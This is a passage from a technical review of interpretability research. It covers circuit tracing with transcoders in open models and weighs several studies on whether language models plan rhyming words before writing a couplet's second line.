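In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to pictures, which Anthropic's case studies did not cover. They trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts pictures. A separate network turns each picture into 256 tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. A feature that fires on one of these tokens can't be interpreted from text, so the researchers also mapped which parts of the picture the token drew on.

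Their cases include arithmetic in pictures, the model's wrong description of a six-fingered hand, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only in later layers. To test their explanations, the researchers changed features and copied parts of one circuit into another, and judged the results by reading them. They ran these experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the experiments would have to be repeated in the original Gemma to show whether the explanations fit it too.

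### How much of the influence the graphs explain

The other transcoder graphs also describe a replacement model, so it matters how much of the original model's computation they account for. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with CLT-Forge, so roughly a fifth of the influence on the answer comes from error terms.

The simplified diagrams that people read explain less. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma, the human-made diagram on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo calculate that these features carry 30% of the prompt's influence on the answer. Their program grouped 458 features, which carry 53%. So even for the best-confirmed circuit, the diagrams leave out 47% to 70% of the influence. In many other graphs, according to the joint report, error terms completely block the important paths.

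### Can a CLT skip a step?

A graph can also have small error terms and still describe the wrong steps. Suppose layer 5 of a model turns A into B, and layer 15 turns B into C. The CLT is trained only to predict each layer's output with few active features. It can therefore use a single feature that detects A and writes B into layer 5 and C into layer 15, instead of two separate features. Both predictions are right, but the graph has a direct path from A to C. Removing B from the real model would also remove C, which the graph would not predict.

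Conversely, Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph may show an indirect effect that doesn't exist in the model, which they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They reply that they form their groups before measuring any effects and give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which don't depend on the replacement model.

The evidence for two-step recall is fairly strong. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip intermediate steps, but this would hide the Texas step rather than create it, and changing the Texas features changes the answer. Analyzing Llama's neurons without a CLT reveals the same step. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a CLT could have created it by skipping the intermediate step.

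PLTs can't skip steps in this way because each of their features writes to a single layer. Their lower replacement scores don't show that CLTs are more faithful, since a CLT could score higher just by skipping steps. If a tenth of the input at each step comes from error terms, a path with two steps keeps 81% of the influence and a path with one step keeps 90%.

CLTs may have an advantage because their extra connections carry forward the linear part of what each MLP layer does. If so, adding a linear connection to PLTs should close the gap. The joint report tested PLTs with this addition. In GPT-2 they predicted the MLP outputs better, but their replacement scores were generally no higher. The report leaves open what a CLT's connections correspond to in the model.

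### Bringing attention back in

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, followed features back through individual attention heads in open models. The contribution of an earlier token through one head is

attention weight × (what the head copies from the token, measured along the feature's encoder direction)

If a head gives a token a weight of 0.5 and what it copies from that token measures 4 along that direction, the head contributes 2. These contributions show which head carried the information and from which token, and the researchers use them to write better feature labels. But the attention weights stay frozen, as in attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues plan to add attention to CLT-Forge, which they call an important next step.

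### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, where each number mixes the contributions of many neurons. They used the neurons' own values instead, and compared them with Llama Scope's SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They measured the difference in score between the right and wrong verb, and for a circuit C they computed

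faithfulness = (score with only C working − score with nothing working) / (full score − score with nothing working)

A unit is "not working" when it is held at its average value. If the full model scores 4, the disabled model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, and should be close to 0.

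Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. A better way to choose the neurons removed that difference. It freezes attention and normalisation, as an attribution graph does, but also corrects for double counting. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that depend on the same input. If these are 2x and 3x, the neuron's value is 6x². At x = 1 the value is 6, but the gradient multiplied by the input gives 12, so the method halves the result. About 200 neurons chosen this way scored close to perfect on both measures.

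Neurons are the model's own parts, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, which removes two of the main doubts about CLT graphs. But Arora and colleagues compared neurons numerically only with SAEs, on one grammatical task, and compared them with CLTs only through case studies. They point out that Anthropic had tested neurons only by dropping the weakly active ones, not by running its tracing method on all of them, so neither group has yet made the direct comparison.

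The neuron circuits are also hard to read. When the researchers removed connections as well as neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to hold faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated system to group and describe the neurons.

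## Do open models plan rhymes ahead, as Claude was reported to do?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A language model could write that line without looking for a rhyme until the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it. Anthropic's team expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to use the first method but reported that it used the second.

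### The carrot and the rabbit

The team gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" had an important group of features at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line.

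To test the graph, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" from another poem, one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also shaped the words before the rhyme. When the team suppressed them, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

The team then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the sample successes ends in "hare", so the team may have counted near matches. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan.

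### What counts as planning

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits Anthropic's result into three claims:

- Steering works at only one position in the text.
- That position is the line break.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is weak evidence of planning without the other two, because a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also have one sensitive position, just before the rhyme.

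Researchers also distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation at an early token causes the model to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, that representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen require both before they call a behavior planning. For example, an "Austin" feature may already be active when a model reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that feature may stop the model from saying "Austin". But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital, so this is not backward planning.

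### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task simpler than poetry. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". A model can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it has already selected the noun. They traced circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the circuit-tracer library. Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the study isn't independent of the company.

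All the models did well when the right article was "a". The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. In that model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made it more likely. Multiplying them also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article, but multiplying random features did not.

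The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly. To check this, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the test. The effects became much weaker, so the planning features seem to work largely through later features.

Results were similar for "is" and "are". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had done the subtraction but had not used the answer to choose the verb. In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", the models had few features for the upcoming noun and the interventions had little effect.

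### Couplets in Qwen3

For the poetry test, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the smaller models wrote the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Given "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest model ended its line with "sing", which doesn't rhyme.

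The graphs suggested that the models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line end made the models attend back to the first line and copy its features for the sound of the rhyme.

The researchers then tested whether those sound features control the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original sound features by −3 and added another couplet's sound features at 7 times their usual strength. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is evidence of planning, but it is weaker than Anthropic's because the features represent a sound rather than a chosen word.

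To test for backward planning, researchers also need to check whether changing the target rhyme changes the words leading up to it. One of the model's own lines was "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". If the model plans backward, steering it toward words that rhyme with "light" might make it write "Hope flickers in the dead of" instead, because "night" follows more easily from that than from "Hope flickers where the shadows".

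Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered models fill it in. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so although steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. Without steering, the models still completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

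The researchers did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they traced. Jacopin writes that they "reproduce rhyme planning on Qwen3 models with CLTs", which overstates their findings and names the wrong kind of transcoder.

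### A more positive result from 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered models without transcoders. They took the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, and added it to the model's activations at a single token. They tried this with ten groups of rhyming words in 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

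Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one did without steering. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward rhymes with "light".

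To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text didn't require a rhyme, but the intended rhyme still appeared more often than chance in every model, and about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion weights.

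This result can be compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's because the two tests measure different things. A line can pass the test that deletes the first line even if just its last phrase leads up to the rhyme, as "sun and" leads up to "rain". In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in the examples studied, and they usually mattered only toward the end of the line. This is consistent with the short-range features in Qwen3.

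The Qwen3 test is stricter because it measures whether the new wording helps a model that is already being steered toward the new rhyme. Its steering also succeeded less often, so many of the steered lines may never have adapted to the new rhyme. Together, the two studies give stronger evidence for planning over the last few words than for planning over a whole line.

The two studies also differ on "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift the choice of article in all 23 models by steering toward a different noun, while the smallest Qwen3 models in the other study always wrote "a". The prompts may explain the difference, because Maar and colleagues showed one example of each article and kept only questions that fairly small models could answer.

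### The last word or the line break

Another problem with steering at the last word of the first line is that it may change which word the model rhymes with. If an intervention makes the model process "wing" as "light", the second line should rhyme with "light" even if the model doesn't use the rhyme until the end of that line. An effect at the line break is more informative because it shows that the model moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

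Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions by activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, ending for example in "fright" and "fear", and copied the activation at one token from one run into the other. They then counted how often the second line took on the other version's rhyme. These are some of their results when they copied every layer at that token:

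| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B clearly relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, influence over the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Copying a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break could produce about 90% of that effect. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but that is still far above the results for the other models.

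Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B therefore have information about the rhyme at the line break but don't seem to use it. Someone who relied on probes alone could have concluded that all three families plan there.

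Even Gemma 3 27B can still rhyme well without attending to the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both, it rhymed badly only when both were blocked. Anthropic's result for Haiku suggests a greater dependence on the line break, but it came from steering with features for whole words. Features for the sound of "grab it" might have had an effect at the last word too.

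### The carrot prompt in Gemma, and plans in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's carrot prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted an SAE feature as a plan only if it promoted a later word and if subtracting it at an earlier token changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word.

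No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only immediately before Gemma wrote the word, and the rest of the circuit responded to sounds and to phrases such as "had to grab". The researchers therefore think Gemma improvised the rhyme.

The same model sometimes appeared to plan when writing short Python programs. Of 60 tasks that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 unclassified. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting that "1" was active before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

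Another example is less convincing. Gemma had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, and the researchers traced its plan to write "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find". Such a feature can hardly contain the formula, so suppressing it may have disrupted the program for another reason.

The version of Gemma without chat training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It also had planning features, but some promoted the wrong token. When it wrote a wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers, suppressing a competing feature for a minus sign produced the right formula. Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training refines planning but doesn't create it.

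### Jacopin's stress test

Jacopin made the closest attempt to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment. The attempt covered seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, using four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and six open CLTs. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the last word. Jacopin steered at every token in turn, at eight strengths.

In each combination, steering worked at only one position, which was never a line break. It was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. Only two combinations had effects large enough to change the text, with the added word reaching a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In a larger set of 444 poem and rhyme pairs, all 247 pairs with a detectable effect had it at the last token.

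Random features, used as a control, also usually had their greatest effect at the last token, where they raised the probability of the word they most promote, though never above 0.003. The last token feeds directly into the next prediction, so almost any feature that promotes a word should have the most influence there. A single sensitive position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The control doesn't explain Anthropic's result, because the sensitive position in Haiku was several tokens before the rhyme.

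A poem with only one missing word leaves little to plan, so Jacopin ran a second test in which the models wrote the whole fourth line. The steering took place at the line break before it. Over 36 runs and four conditions, the models wrote 8,640 lines. The table compares lines without steering and with the full intervention, which suppresses the natural rhyme and adds another word:

| Model and CLT | Lines per condition | Line opens with the added word | Line ends in the added word's rhyme |
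|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

In Gemma, the intervention had a strong but brief effect. Adding "around" produced lines such as "Around the town, she went about", which open with the new word but keep the old rhyme. The increase from 21 to 38 lines with the new rhyme is misleading, because some of those lines repeat "around" at the end. Among lines without the word, the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. These results rule out anything close to Anthropic's 70% for the features and models tested.

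In the last test, which used no features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the activations at the line break after that word from one poem to the other, at every layer. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases (0.9%), compared with 4 without copying, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma 2 2B produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of its unaltered lines, so even a complete transfer would have switched the rhyme in only about 28% of cases.

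The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they held some information about the preceding word. Gemma didn't use it for the rhyme, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found in most of their models. Jacopin ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B because Llama didn't rhyme often enough on the poems the test required.

### Missing steering settings

Anthropic gave no numerical steering strength for its poetry experiments, so Jacopin had to search for one. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, the CLT and the rhyme. In one case the effect weakened steadily as the strength increased. Testing only one strength could therefore miss an effect.

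The choice of feature mattered even more. In Qwen3 0.6B, replacing one added feature with another raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times. The resulting probability was still only 0.009, because the normal probability was so small. Such ratios can overstate an effect that a reader of the model's text would almost never see. Jacopin recommends reporting the probability before and after steering, along with the effect on the text. Anthropic had not reported the probability without steering.

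Maar and colleagues' method is less sensitive to this problem because it has a natural scale. Adding the average difference once moves the average activation for one rhyme exactly onto the average for the other. They used 1.5 times that difference for every model. Activation patching is easier to repeat because it doesn't require choosing a strength.

Coding errors can also create false evidence of planning. In an earlier analysis, Jacopin read activations from the wrong point in the layer and reported that rhyme features were active just before the rhyme. At the right point, their activations were exactly zero. The steering results didn't depend on these activation readings.

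### Did Jacopin steer with the right features?

Anthropic found its features by tracing back from "rabbit" in an attribution graph. Jacopin instead searched the CLTs for features whose decoder directions point toward rhyming words. This search favors features that promote the next word, which could be why "around" appeared at the start of the line. It could miss a feature that represents a planned word without promoting it immediately.

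Jacopin chose this method because "no attribution-graph tooling exists for these open CLTs at consumer scale". This appears to be wrong for three of the six CLTs, which match in model and size the ones that circuit-tracer's developers trained, including the one used for their Dallas graph. Jacopin also checked the new code against circuit-tracer. Jacopin's graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory, just above the minimum that its developers recommend for Gemma 2 2B, although graphs for a large CLT may need more. The statement may still be true of the three Qwen3 CLTs.

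Jacopin tried to make up for the limited search by examining every feature active at the line breaks. Features pointing toward the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. This check also relied on decoder directions, so it could have missed the same kinds of features as the search did. Attribution graphs for a few of the poems would be a better check.

### Weighing the explanations

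Weaker transcoders could explain some of the failed steering. The size of the effect varied by more than a factor of a million between combinations, which Jacopin attributes mainly to the CLTs. Some of the steering could also have failed because the search was for the wrong features. But neither problem can explain the patching results, because patching doesn't involve transcoders or features. For Gemma 2 2B, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use a plan stored at the line break to produce the rhyme.

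Larger models in the same family generally rhyme and plan better, but size only partly explains which models use the line break to plan. Llama 3 70B doesn't rely on it, while Gemma 2 9B responds to steering there and the larger Gemma 3 12B shows no effect when patched. Chat training doesn't seem to decide it, because Maar and colleagues found the line-break effect in versions of the two Gemma models with and without such training. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, while those of Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them. That difference alone can't explain the results, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma 3 27B differs.

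None of these results shows that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. Gemma 3 27B comes closest to the reported mechanism, but the main tests on it measured whether a line ended with a word from the right rhyme group. The model's activations at the line break might therefore represent only a sound, such as the ending of "light", whereas Anthropic reported features for particular words. Tracing couplets in Gemma 3 27B with the PLTs already available for it could show whether there are word features at the line break, and researchers could then test whether changing those features alters the whole line.
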